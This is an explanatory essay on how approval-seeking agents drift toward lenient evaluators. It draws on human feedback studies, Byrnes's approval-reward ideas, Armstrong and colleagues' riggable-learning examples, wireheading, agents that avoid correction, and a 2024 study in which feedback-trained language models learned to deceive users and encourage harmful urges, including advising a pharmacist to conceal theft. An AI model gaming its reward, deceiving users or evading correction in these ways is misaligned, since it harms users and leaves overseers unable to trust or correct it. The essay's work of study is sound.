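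Suppose that Alex is 90% sure of being careful and thinks there is a 50% chance that a new reviewer is reliable. The reviewer calls Alex careless. From Alex's point of view, a reliable reviewer had only a 10% chance of saying so, while one answering at random had a 50% chance. The probability that the reviewer is reliable is therefore

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

One criticism has reduced Alex's trust in the reviewer from 50% to 17%. If the reviewer now denies another trait that Alex is equally sure of, trust falls to about 4%, and Alex has little reason to ask again. If the reviewer had called Alex careful instead, trust would have risen to 64%. The size of the drop depends heavily on how sure Alex was to begin with. If Alex had been only 60% sure of being careful, one criticism would have lowered trust to 44%.

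Markant tested the model on 156 people, who rated themselves on 16 traits and then answered questions like those asked in job interviews. They believed that an AI would use their answers to predict their traits. In fact, Markant set every prediction to either match or contradict the person's own ratings. People who received four contradictory predictions came to see the AI as less reliable and were less interested in hearing more from it. As the model had predicted, their trust fell further when the predictions concerned traits central to how they saw themselves, such as being respectful.

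Vanity may have played some part. Most participants had a good opinion of themselves, so the predictions that matched their ratings were usually also the flattering ones, and people were more interested in hearing about positive traits than negative ones. But judging evaluators by whether they agree with you doesn't require vanity, so a machine could do it too. An AGI that was sure of its work and had no other way to check it would come to trust the reviewers who agreed with it, and could discount its critics even if it was sincerely trying to find out who was reliable.

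The same reasoning can also protect critics who have an established reputation. They can change someone's mind about themselves, while an unknown critic mostly loses credibility. Markant cites a 2022 study by Ewa Szumowska and colleagues in which people preferred feedback that matched their self-views if it came from an ordinary peer, but were more open to contradiction from an expert. In the example, if Alex had started out 95% sure that the reviewer was reliable, one criticism would have lowered that to about 79% and reduced Alex's confidence in being careful from 90% to about 19%.

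### Experts who ask what they did wrong

Finkelstein and Fishbach argue in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* that people seek more criticism as they gain expertise. They asked 87 students of French how interested they were in two kinds of teacher, one who emphasises what students do well and one who emphasises their mistakes and how to fix them. On a seven-point scale, advanced students rated their interest at 5.45 for the teacher who emphasises mistakes and 4.25 for the other. Beginners were about equally interested in both.

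In another study, students listed what they did to help the environment. They could then ask a consultant which of these actions were effective or which were ineffective, but not both. Of those active in environmental groups, 92% asked which were ineffective, compared with 74% of the others. Simply feeling like an expert produced a similar difference. The researchers asked 73 women how often they cared for their nails, using answer scales that made some feel like experts and others like beginners. All of the women who felt like experts chose to hear how they could improve, compared with 74% of those who felt like beginners.

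The researchers also followed 26 students through six short rounds of typing in German, a language they had not studied. Half of them chose negative feedback after the first round, and 82% did so after the last. In a longer version with 232 people, those near the end typed an average of 16.2 words after criticism and 14.5 after praise. People who had just started did better after praise.

Finkelstein and Fishbach think feedback means different things to beginners and experts. Beginners are still finding out whether they care about the task and can do it, and praise reassures them. Experts have settled that and want to know whether they are making enough progress, so criticism motivates them more. A simpler explanation could be that experts make few mistakes. Professional pianists rarely hit wrong notes, so they learn more from hearing about one than from hearing that the rest were right.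 Finkelstein and Fishbach favour their own explanation, partly because people tend to judge experts by higher standards, which would keep criticism common.

These results offer only limited reassurance about how people choose evaluators, because the criticism was mild and useful, and the researchers deliberately excluded needless flattery and needless harm. A consultant who says that some items need more careful sorting before recycling hasn't expressed a low opinion of anyone, whereas the students in the story experiment were judged. People may be happy to hear about their mistakes and still avoid someone who thinks they're mediocre.

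The experts in these studies cared about speaking French or protecting the environment, so their tendency to ask for corrections might not carry over to an AGI that cared only about approval, even though it would be an expert at many things. Such an AGI would want criticism only if it led to more approval later. It would have a good reason to ask a strict reviewer to find the errors in a report that an even stricter committee was going to read, but no reason to ask if the committee approved everything.

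### What keeps people from choosing flatterers

People need their critics. A writer may dislike an editor's comments but would rather hear them from the editor than from the public. Green and colleagues report that people who had dropped a critic did poorly on a later task that depended on the critic's advice. That result calls for the same caution as the rest of their work, but it is hardly surprising.

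An AGI could get correction and approval from different sources. People who want someone to find their mistakes usually have to ask another person, and they learn what that person thinks of them in the process. An AGI could run automated tests on its code or check its proofs with software, neither of which involves approval or disapproval. It could therefore find most of its mistakes without critics and get its approval from admirers, and the quality of its work might never drop enough to alert anyone to its choice of evaluators.

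The AGI would depend on people for knowledge of what people want longer than for anything else. No test would show that a family hates the kitchen it designed. If it learned to predict such reactions, it would need to ask people less often, and some of the remaining complaints would be mistaken. Because it would be right to discount some complaints, it would find it harder to notice when it was wrong to discount others.

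Outsiders also notice whom people listen to, and may think less of someone surrounded by admirers. The closest experiments concern self-praise rather than the choice of judges, and their results are mixed. *Roles of the MPFC and insula in impression management under social observation* cites earlier findings that people praise themselves less in public and that others prefer modest people to those who praise themselves. Its own experiment found neither effect. Participants who knew others were watching them criticised themselves less, but praised themselves just as much.

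How well people know each other may matter more. A meta-analysis by Dufner (2018) found that people who see themselves too favourably make a better impression on strangers, but this advantage disappears once others know them well. Old friends and colleagues are therefore probably the outsiders most likely to object to someone's circle of flatterers. An AGI that dealt briefly with thousands of people might have few of these, so it could keep making good first impressions without ever dealing with anyone who had known it long enough for the advantage to disappear.

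Overseers could watch an AGI far more closely than anyone can watch a person. They could log every request for review and calculate how often each reviewer approves, how often other reviewers agree, and whether the AGI is sending more of its work to lenient reviewers. This would reveal a change that people rarely notice in themselves, but it would restrain the AGI only if somebody acted on the results or if the AGI cared what the people reading the logs thought of it.

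Flattery also loses value as evidence when everyone gets it. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 80% of good work and 20% of bad work. If a piece of work has an even chance of being good, the reviewer's approval raises that chance to 80%, while approval from a flatterer who approves everything leaves it at 50%. Someone who wants to know whether their work is good therefore gains nothing by asking the flatterer.

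This restraint affects what people believe more than what they enjoy. In Kwang and Swann's review, people's feelings favoured praise even when their judgments did not. An AGI would be good at working out how little a flatterer's approval reveals about the quality of its work, but knowing this need not make the approval less rewarding. In Byrnes's model, approval is rewarding because someone the AGI likes seems pleased, as a flatterer does. For the restraint to work, designers would have to make the reward depend on how informative the approval is, or give the AGI a separate desire to know how good its work is.

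### Flattery of the powerful

Power weakens all of these restraints. A chief executive can replace a critical adviser with an agreeable one and still have a staff to do the work. Outsiders may notice but have reasons to keep quiet. Praise also becomes less informative, because the people giving it depend on the person they praise.

Suppose an executive's subordinates approve 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. If ten of them independently approve a plan, its chance of being good rises only from 50% to about 63%. One approval from the careful reviewer above would raise it to 80%. Yet on Byrnes's account of why powerful people collect flunkies, ten compliments from subordinates could be more rewarding than one from a respected critic. An executive who mistook the subordinates for ten careful reviewers would conclude that the odds in favour of the plan were more than a million to one.

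Even so, a chief executive can't dismiss every source of bad news. Customers stop buying and competitors catch up whether or not anyone in the office mentions it. An AGI would face similar correction wherever its work had to succeed in practice, but much less where success only meant people saying they were satisfied.

We cannot infer from the human evidence what would happen if one side had nearly all the power, because even executives are subject to courts, illness and rivals, while a superintelligence might be beyond the reach of everyone it dealt with. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses this case in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether honesty and helpfulness can survive such an imbalance, and both characters argue from his own behaviour.

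The pessimist starts with a theory popular among people Byrnes knows, that humans mostly act to raise their future prestige and deceive themselves about it. The pessimist doesn't think this explains everything, but considers it a real motive and a disastrous one for a superintelligence to have. The pessimist is suspicious even of Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes thinks he is more scrupulous than most people, yet when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this only because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and the idea of being caught would then make no sense to it. On this view, the wish for approval makes people cooperate only while they have comparable power and can catch and shame one another.

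The optimist replies that the wish for approval also makes people proud of being a certain kind of person, and that this pride doesn't depend on an audience. Byrnes worries about someone catching him in a lie even if that person wouldn't mind the lie much. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident he is right, though he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should mind the disagreement more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes cares about being honest and correct, and can fail at that in private too. Fear of detection alone wouldn't make an AGI safe, since it could wait until it had a good enough plan.

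The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with reality, including real approval and a real chance that someone will discover a lie. The optimist suggests that designers might be able to find out what causes this need in humans and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this, because gut reactions that stop responding to experience will eventually no longer fit the world.

Byrnes takes a position between them. He thinks that motives such as honesty can withstand extreme differences in power, but only with a particular kind of setup. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because people he admires love it, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine, so he enjoys hearing other people enthuse about it, starts to admire them, and becomes proud of being someone they would approve of.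 Byrnes hopes that a liking for resolving confusion could grow into pride in being truthful. That hope depends on the desire-first route, though he is still hazy about some of the details.

The desire-first route reverses the usual worry about evaluators. Bob admires people because of his love of wine, not because they will think well of him, and he may end up wanting the respect of very demanding tasters. An AGI that hated confusion might similarly come to admire people who clear it up, including people who find its mistakes, and it would have little interest in flatterers.

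Byrnes thinks an AGI that wants immediate approval will tell people what they want to hear, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. Pride in being helpful doesn't solve the problem, in his view, because most people don't find it kind or helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. He therefore wants an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but calls it his favourite because the alternatives seem worse.

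The evidence that such a temperament could survive great power is mostly Byrnes's introspection, and he admits that his experience may not be typical. He also developed his honesty among people who could catch him lying. He would plausibly stay honest without them, but we can't tell from his behaviour so far.

Even an AGI that still wanted to be right might stop listening to people. Wanting to be right makes flattery unattractive, but Markant's model shows how someone who wants the truth can still dismiss an accurate critic. A very capable AGI would often be justifiably confident, so it would see many human objections as noise. Its reviewers would need to earn its trust on questions it could check, for example by finding errors it had missed, before asking it to believe them on questions it couldn't check.

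## Reward maximisation: what happens when an agent can choose its evaluator

A reinforcement learner can come to avoid strict evaluators if it is rewarded for approval and has some influence over who gives it. A person who drops a critic is usually protecting something, such as self-esteem or a firm belief about their own work, but the learner can develop this behaviour without having any opinion of itself.

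Suppose an agent writes reports and chooses one of two reviewers for each. The strict reviewer approves 30% of reports and the lenient one approves 80%, although both receive equally good reports. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. At first it is equally likely to pick either reviewer, but training can change those odds.

### How training favours the lenient reviewer

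Many learning agents choose between options with a softmax rule, which gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, only the gap between the scores matters. If the lenient reviewer's score is higher by θ, the agent picks that reviewer with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The agent's average reward per report is 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π). Training changes θ in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which this average rises as θ rises:

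π(1 − π)(0.8 − 0.3)

Here π(1 − π) is how quickly the probability responds to a change in θ, and 0.8 − 0.3 is how much more reward the lenient reviewer gives. When π = 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The gradient is positive whenever the agent has some chance of picking either reviewer, so the average update makes the lenient one more likely.

The agent can come to favour a lenient reviewer without noticing that the reviewer is lenient. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, an approval raises the score of whichever reviewer gave it, and a rejection changes nothing. If the agent sends out 100 reports at even odds, each reviewer gets about 50, of which the lenient one approves 40 and the strict one 15. Each approval moves θ by half a step, so the lenient reviewer's approvals raise it by 20 steps and the strict reviewer's lower it by 7.5, for a net rise of 12.5 steps, or 0.125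 per report. If each update moves θ by the full gradient, the lenient reviewer's share reaches 90% after about 26 updates and 99% after about 215.

The agent would still choose the strict reviewer if that reviewer's approval were worth more than 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as the lenient reviewer's. In the simplified version of Byrnes's model, the idol's opinion had 4.5 times the weight of the flatterer's, which would be enough. But the agent would return to the lenient reviewer if that ratio fell below about 2.7.

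Training favours whoever approves most of this particular agent's work, which is not always the person with the lowest standards. For a very capable agent, it may be an expert. For example, a careful reviewer might approve 98% of good reports and 2% of bad ones, while a confused reviewer approves 70% of everything. If 40% of an agent's reports are good, the careful reviewer approves about 40% of them, so the agent does better with the confused one. If 95% are good, the careful reviewer approves 93%, and training favours the careful reviewer. The two reviewers approve the same share when about 71% of the reports are good.

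Something similar may happen to gifted people. In the comments on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a reader asked whether people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao go into mathematics because others can check their results there. Byrnes thought that admiration for their mathematics and heckling for everything else could be part of the explanation, but that such people also love mathematics. An AGI might therefore seek excellent judges for its proofs and lenient ones for its advice on strategy, where even experts struggle to tell good work from bad.

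### Removing the pull

One remedy is to compare each verdict with the reviewer's own average. An approval from the lenient reviewer then earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a rejection costs 0.8. An approval from the strict reviewer earns 0.7 and a rejection costs 0.3. The average reward is now

lenient: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

strict: 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0

so the gradient between them vanishes. The agent has no reason to prefer the strict reviewer either, even though approval from that reviewer is now worth more than three times as much.

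The averages have to be separate. Reinforcement learning systems often subtract a single average, called a baseline, from every reward to make training less noisy. Here, that would subtract 0.55 from every reward and leave the lenient reviewer still 0.5 ahead.

Even a separate average for each reviewer can hide differences between kinds of work. If the lenient reviewer approves 95% of financial reports and 65% of technical ones, and averages 80% overall, the agent still gains 0.15 each time it sends that reviewer a financial report. The averages should also come from a fixed set of work. If they came from the agent's own recent reports, it could send the strict reviewer some poor work to lower that reviewer's average, then collect extra reward for ordinary work. Lasting improvements would also stop earning extra reward once the averages rose to reflect them.

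The other remedy is for someone other than the agent to assign the reviewers. Changing θ then doesn't affect who reads a report, so it doesn't affect the reward, and the gradient is zero. The agent can still learn to write what its assigned reviewers like. If it can tell which reviewer it has, it can write differently for each. Researchers have tested whether language models learn to do this with their users.

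Even when reviewers are assigned, the agent also keeps some less obvious choices. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. It could choose whom to ask about what, wait to ask until someone is tired, or use an ambiguous word. If it generalises from examples, it could also choose the example that gets the answer it wants. For instance, people respond differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, even though the cases are formally quite similar.

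### A child who asks a parent what to value

The report writer's evaluators only approve or reject its reports, but the answers Armstrong's agent receives determine what it will value from then on. If some values are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may prefer to ask people who will teach it the easier ones.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer completely. The child gets a reward of 10 for learning to value banking and 1 for learning to value medicine, because the example assumes that banking is easier to succeed in. The outcome depends on what the child believes about the parents before asking.

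Suppose first that the child knows the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. There is a 50% chance that both would say "banker" and a 50% chance that both would say "doctor", so the expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 whichever parent the child asks. The parents' answer is already fixed, so the child can only discover it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable.

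Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The expected reward is still 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't steer the result in a preferred direction. A learning process with this property is unriggable. But this process is no longer uninfluenceable, because there is a 25% chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that case, the child's choice of parent, rather than any fact about the world, determines which career is right.

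Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother gives a reward of 10 and asking the father gives 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child appears to be asking for advice but is choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the agent can influence the expected result through its actions.

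The formal definitions work with averages of whole reward functions, not just with the numbers 10 and 1. Let h be a history of everything the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that R is the right reward function given that history. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

Σ P(h | policy) Σ P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy the agent could follow from any point onward. The first sum is over histories and the second is over reward functions. In the first two cases the average is half the banker's reward function and half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. In the third it is entirely one or the other.

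The process is uninfluenceable if a probability P(R | μ) links each reward function to the environment μ alone, and the agent's belief after any history is its best estimate of that link:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum is over possible environments. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the reverse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, given a large enough set of possible environments.

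All three cases could have the same parents and the same rule for learning from them, and differ only in how much the child knows about the parents. An AGI that knew nothing about its evaluators might therefore be unable to rig its learning when its designers first tested it, but become able to as it learned more about the evaluators.

### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess and a coin decides its side. It gets a reward of 1 for a white win if it plays white, or for a black win if it plays black. Before the coin lands, the agent can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses the switch gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

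The same trick could work with reviewers. For example, one reviewer might approve 90% of the agent's computer code and 30% of its prose, while the other does the reverse. The agent produces equal amounts of code and prose, and a rule requires each reviewer to judge half of the work. If the agent assigns the work at random, 60% is approved on average. If it sends all the code to the first reviewer and all the prose to the second, 90% is approved. Each reviewer still judges half of the work, so counting how often the agent uses each one would not reveal any drift.

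Armstrong had found a related gap in 2015 and proposed "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent's actions cannot change the probability it expects to assign to any value being correct. The agent can still learn, just as someone can learn from a thermometer without knowing beforehand which way the reading will change their estimate. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, similarly restrict an agent's actions so that it can learn what to value from rewards but gains nothing by tampering with them.

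Armstrong's counterexample, based on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, has an agent evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It will be able to produce three of the easier one or one of the harder, but it doesn't yet know which is easier. If it asks nobody, it will do the easier thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will say that the harder thing is right, so it will produce one unit of something it then fully values, for a total of 1. It therefore avoids asking. The chance that cakes are right is 50% either way, so this behaviour satisfies the rule about expected values. Armstrong's solution also requires the agent's actions to leave the probability of each value unchanged given any particular fact, such as that cakes are easier.

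An agent with a riggable learning process may make a choice that is certain to be worse by every standard it might learn. In the earlier example, the child's mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the child ends up valuing, neither a committed banker nor a committed doctor would want to ask her. But the child asks her anyway, because doing so gives 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. If the process is riggable, there is always some way of reassigning its reward functions that would lead the best-performing agent to make one. An AGI in this position might use a lot of resources to get a lenient evaluator, even though neither its old standards nor its new ones would justify doing so.

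### The child in a grid world

To see these effects in a working agent, the researchers put the agent, as the child, in a grid of 12 squares. The father was one square from the start and the mother was two squares in the other direction. A pile of money one square away gave a banker a reward of 10, and a stethoscope one square away on the opposite side gave a doctor a reward of 1. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent got advice by walking to a parent, and if it asked nobody, it valued the two careers equally.

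They trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. They also trained a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was the one it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct, so they could compare the standard agent's own measure of its reward with its true reward.

| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
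|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because banking counts fully only once it has heard that answer. The counterfactual agent does not make the walk. In the second case, the standard agent behaves as if it knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it asks neither. It takes the money and counts half its value, although the money is worth nothing under either parent's answer.

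The third case shows that an agent can drift toward an evaluator who isn't lenient. The father is no more likely than the mother to say "banker", but he is closer, so the agent asks him. Half the time the two parents disagree, and the agent then collects the wrong thing. An AGI could likewise come to rely on the reviewer who answers fastest, or on another AI system that is always available, simply because they are easier to ask.

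The experiments use a tiny world and an agent programmed to maximise reward under whatever goal it ends up with, so they show what follows from that instruction, but not how often real systems behave as if they had it.

### Judging by what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is an example of the researchers' general remedy, which they explain with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can set its own goal by writing the reward itself. They can instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write anything in the envelope, but this won't affect its goal.

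To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy and ask what the agent would have learned by following it. In the earlier example, the default could be to send each report to the next reviewer on a rota. If the strict reviewer is next, the agent gets the strict reviewer's verdict even if it sends the report to the lenient one. It expects 0.3 either way, so it gains nothing by switching. The overseers wouldn't need to estimate the strict reviewer's verdict, since they could send that reviewer a copy.

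Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic remedy, which resembles scoring reviewers against their own averages. It adds a correction that cancels any change the agent could have predicted. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, who says "banker". If the child asks the father instead, he says "doctor", but the correction adds the banker reward function and subtracts the doctor one, so the child still values banking. This makes the process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable, so it doesn't protect against tricks like the switch in the chess game.

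Either remedy requires designers to specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it is running. This makes it harder to follow Byrnes's tentative preference for letting an AGI's gut reactions keep learning from feedback.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an AGI with an uninfluenceable process would still have a reason to learn more about what people want, and might interrogate them by force. A counterfactual agent could also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default. For example, if the default assumes a week in which the overseers change nothing, the agent may treat their correction of a serious mistake as irrelevant.

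### An agent that judges by its present standards

A strong objection to all of this is that people often don't think like the child, who asks the mother because it counts the rewards it will get under the values she gives it. A novelist with high standards could get more praise by writing only for fans who love everything, but wouldn't usually think of that as becoming a better novelist, because the books would be worse by the novelist's present standards.

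An ordinary reward maximiser predicts how much reward it will receive. If it could rewrite its reward function to give the highest possible number, it would do so, because it would expect a lot of reward. This is wireheading, a term that recalls experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation until they forgot to eat. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes a different kind of agent, the observation-utility maximiser, and credits the idea to earlier work by Nick Hay. This agent evaluates the future by the standard it has now, and rewriting the function achieves nothing by that standard.

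Suppose that the agent already shares the strict reviewer's standards and has ten reports to send, three of which are good by those standards. The lenient reviewer would approve eight, including the three good ones. The agent can fix half of the reports that a reviewer rejects. If it sends all ten to the strict reviewer, it fixes 3.5 on average and ends up with 6.5 good reports. If it sends them to the lenient reviewer, it fixes only one and ends up with four. An agent that counts good reports therefore chooses the strict reviewer, while a reward maximiser that counts first verdicts chooses the lenient one because it expects eight approvals instead of three.

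Everitt and colleagues express this as a small change in what the agent maximises. A standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function the agent will have by then. The alternative adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the reward function the agent has at time k, when it is planning. A plan therefore can't score higher just because it would make the agent easier to satisfy later.

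### Resisting correction

Judging by its present standards keeps an agent from switching to a more lenient evaluator, but it can also make it refuse to let anyone improve those standards. Suppose the agent that can't decide between cakes and deaths can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks which is right, it will do as it is told. Its present values weigh cakes and deaths equally, rating one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

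Everitt and colleagues show how designers might avoid this, using the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change its reward function by walking over certain squares. A standard agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

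Two agents can both judge outcomes by their present reward function and still behave very differently. The first considers how a change in its reward function would affect its later actions. Its present function rewards rocks, so it avoids the user, whose correction would make it gather diamonds instead. The second plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions, even if that is false. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a change, so it meets the user in the normal course of its work, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

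An AGI of the second kind would neither seek out a more lenient evaluator nor try to avoid one. If its circumstances changed so that it mostly met easily pleased people, and their feedback kept updating its standards, those standards could slip without the AGI choosing that. An AGI of the first kind would protect its standards from this gradual change, including any that were mistaken.

These results also depend on assumptions that approval may violate. One is that the reward function is private, affecting the world only through what the agent does. People would care a lot about whose approval an AGI valued. If they could find out, the AGI might change its motives to please them, much as someone might try to start liking their partner's friends.

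Some tasks require an agent to judge by standards it doesn't have yet. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. If its present goal is evenly split between the two places, it sees no benefit in finding out where the customer is. To deliver the sandwich sensibly, it has to judge its actions by the goal it will have once it knows.

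Dewey's learners weigh each possible future by the values that its evidence would support. But if the evidence comes from people, an agent may be able to influence it. The essay suggests testing such a design by imagining that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If the AI would consider the button worth pressing, the design has a problem. The same test works with a button that replaces every strict reviewer with a lenient one.

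### When approval is the standard

The objection works only if the agent's present standard is something other than getting approval. If the report writer's standard is "people approve of my reports", then eight approvals are better than three, and it has good reason to move to the lenient reviewer even if its standard stays fixed.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) calls an agent's incentive to tamper with its own reward function the "easy problem of wireheading", which observation-utility agents solve. The hard problem arises when the agent's goal is for humans to like its plans, because it can achieve that by manipulating the humans. Switching to an easily pleased human would be a milder way to game the same goal.

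Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever action it estimates its human overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly, rather than planning how to win the most approval over time. A plan to brainwash Hugh might win his approval later, but Hugh as he is now would rate it badly. He would presumably also object to a plan to replace him with somebody less careful.

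Hugh, the overseer, might still approve a replacement for good reasons, such as wanting to retire. If each overseer approved a successor who was slightly easier to please, the agent could end up with a very lenient overseer. Approval-direction gives the current overseer a say in the change but doesn't ensure that they judge successors well.

A more immediate difficulty is that Hugh can't evaluate every plan. Even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and Byrnes thinks an AGI project would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent would therefore need a learned model of Hugh. If the model is more lenient than Hugh, the agent has acquired a lenient evaluator without choosing one. And if the agent searches many plans for the one with the highest predicted approval, it is especially likely to find one that the model overrates.

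The agent may also think of plans that Hugh can't understand, such as a new method in nanotechnology. His opinion of the method is then weak evidence of whether it would work. If the agent uses only plans that he understands, it can't do much more than he could. To use other plans, it needs some way to decide what he would think of them if he knew more, and it could then imagine a Hugh who agrees with it.

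Christiano proposed training methods to deal with these difficulties. Byrnes doubts they would work well, but thinks the underlying idea may be sound because humans already do something like it. In Byrnes's view, ordinary human desires resemble observation-utility agents, and many people would refuse to wirehead because they care about their families or their work, not just about feeling good. Pride resembles approval-direction, since Alex imagines how Hugh would judge a plan before carrying it out.

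This suggests that a powerful general intelligence can evaluate its plans in this way, at least some of the time. It doesn't show how to make an AGI do so reliably, or guarantee that the judge the AGI imagines is human. One commenter on the essay asked what would happen if an AI came to want approval from the collective of its own copies, whose values then drifted. An agent that judges by its present standards would protect that collective's place as its judge as firmly as it would protect Hugh's.

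### Which agents the objection covers

The objection is most convincing for an agent that makes explicit plans and cares about the quality of its work, or about what particular people think of its plans now. Such an agent can foresee that a lenient reviewer would let its mistakes through, and would count that as a loss.

It doesn't cover the report writer at the start of this section. That agent never considers a plan to change reviewers, so it can't reject one. It tries both reviewers, and training strengthens whichever choice brought more approval. An agent with excellent standards could be vulnerable too, if its designers kept training it on approval while it worked. Even if it rejected every plan to seek out flatterers, it might still develop a habit of sending them its drafts.

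A brain-like AGI with something like Approval Reward would judge plans by what it currently cared about, while rewards from real encounters kept changing what it cared about. Designers could protect its choice of evaluators by giving it standards of its own, but training could weaken those standards unless designers also assigned its reviewers or corrected its rewards for leniency.

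## Language models that learn which users are easily pleased

Chatbots don't choose their users, but they are well placed to learn which ones are lenient evaluators, because they talk directly with the people who rate them and some keep notes about a user between conversations. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. A model that was sycophantic only toward users who reward it would be harder to catch than one that was sycophantic toward everyone.

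### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

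They used four kinds of task, and in each of them some harmful behaviour could earn a good rating.

| Task | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
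| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model tended to agree with users about politics and gave some harmful advice, but it rarely did anything else harmful. New behaviour could arise only through random variation in the replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which, at 27 billion parameters, was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

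### Two users in a hundred

In these first tests, every user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for failed bookings, since no user can see the error, but many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than have someone encourage their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings for such encouragement, and others, who gave them for sound advice. The model also received background notes on each user, with hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

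Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

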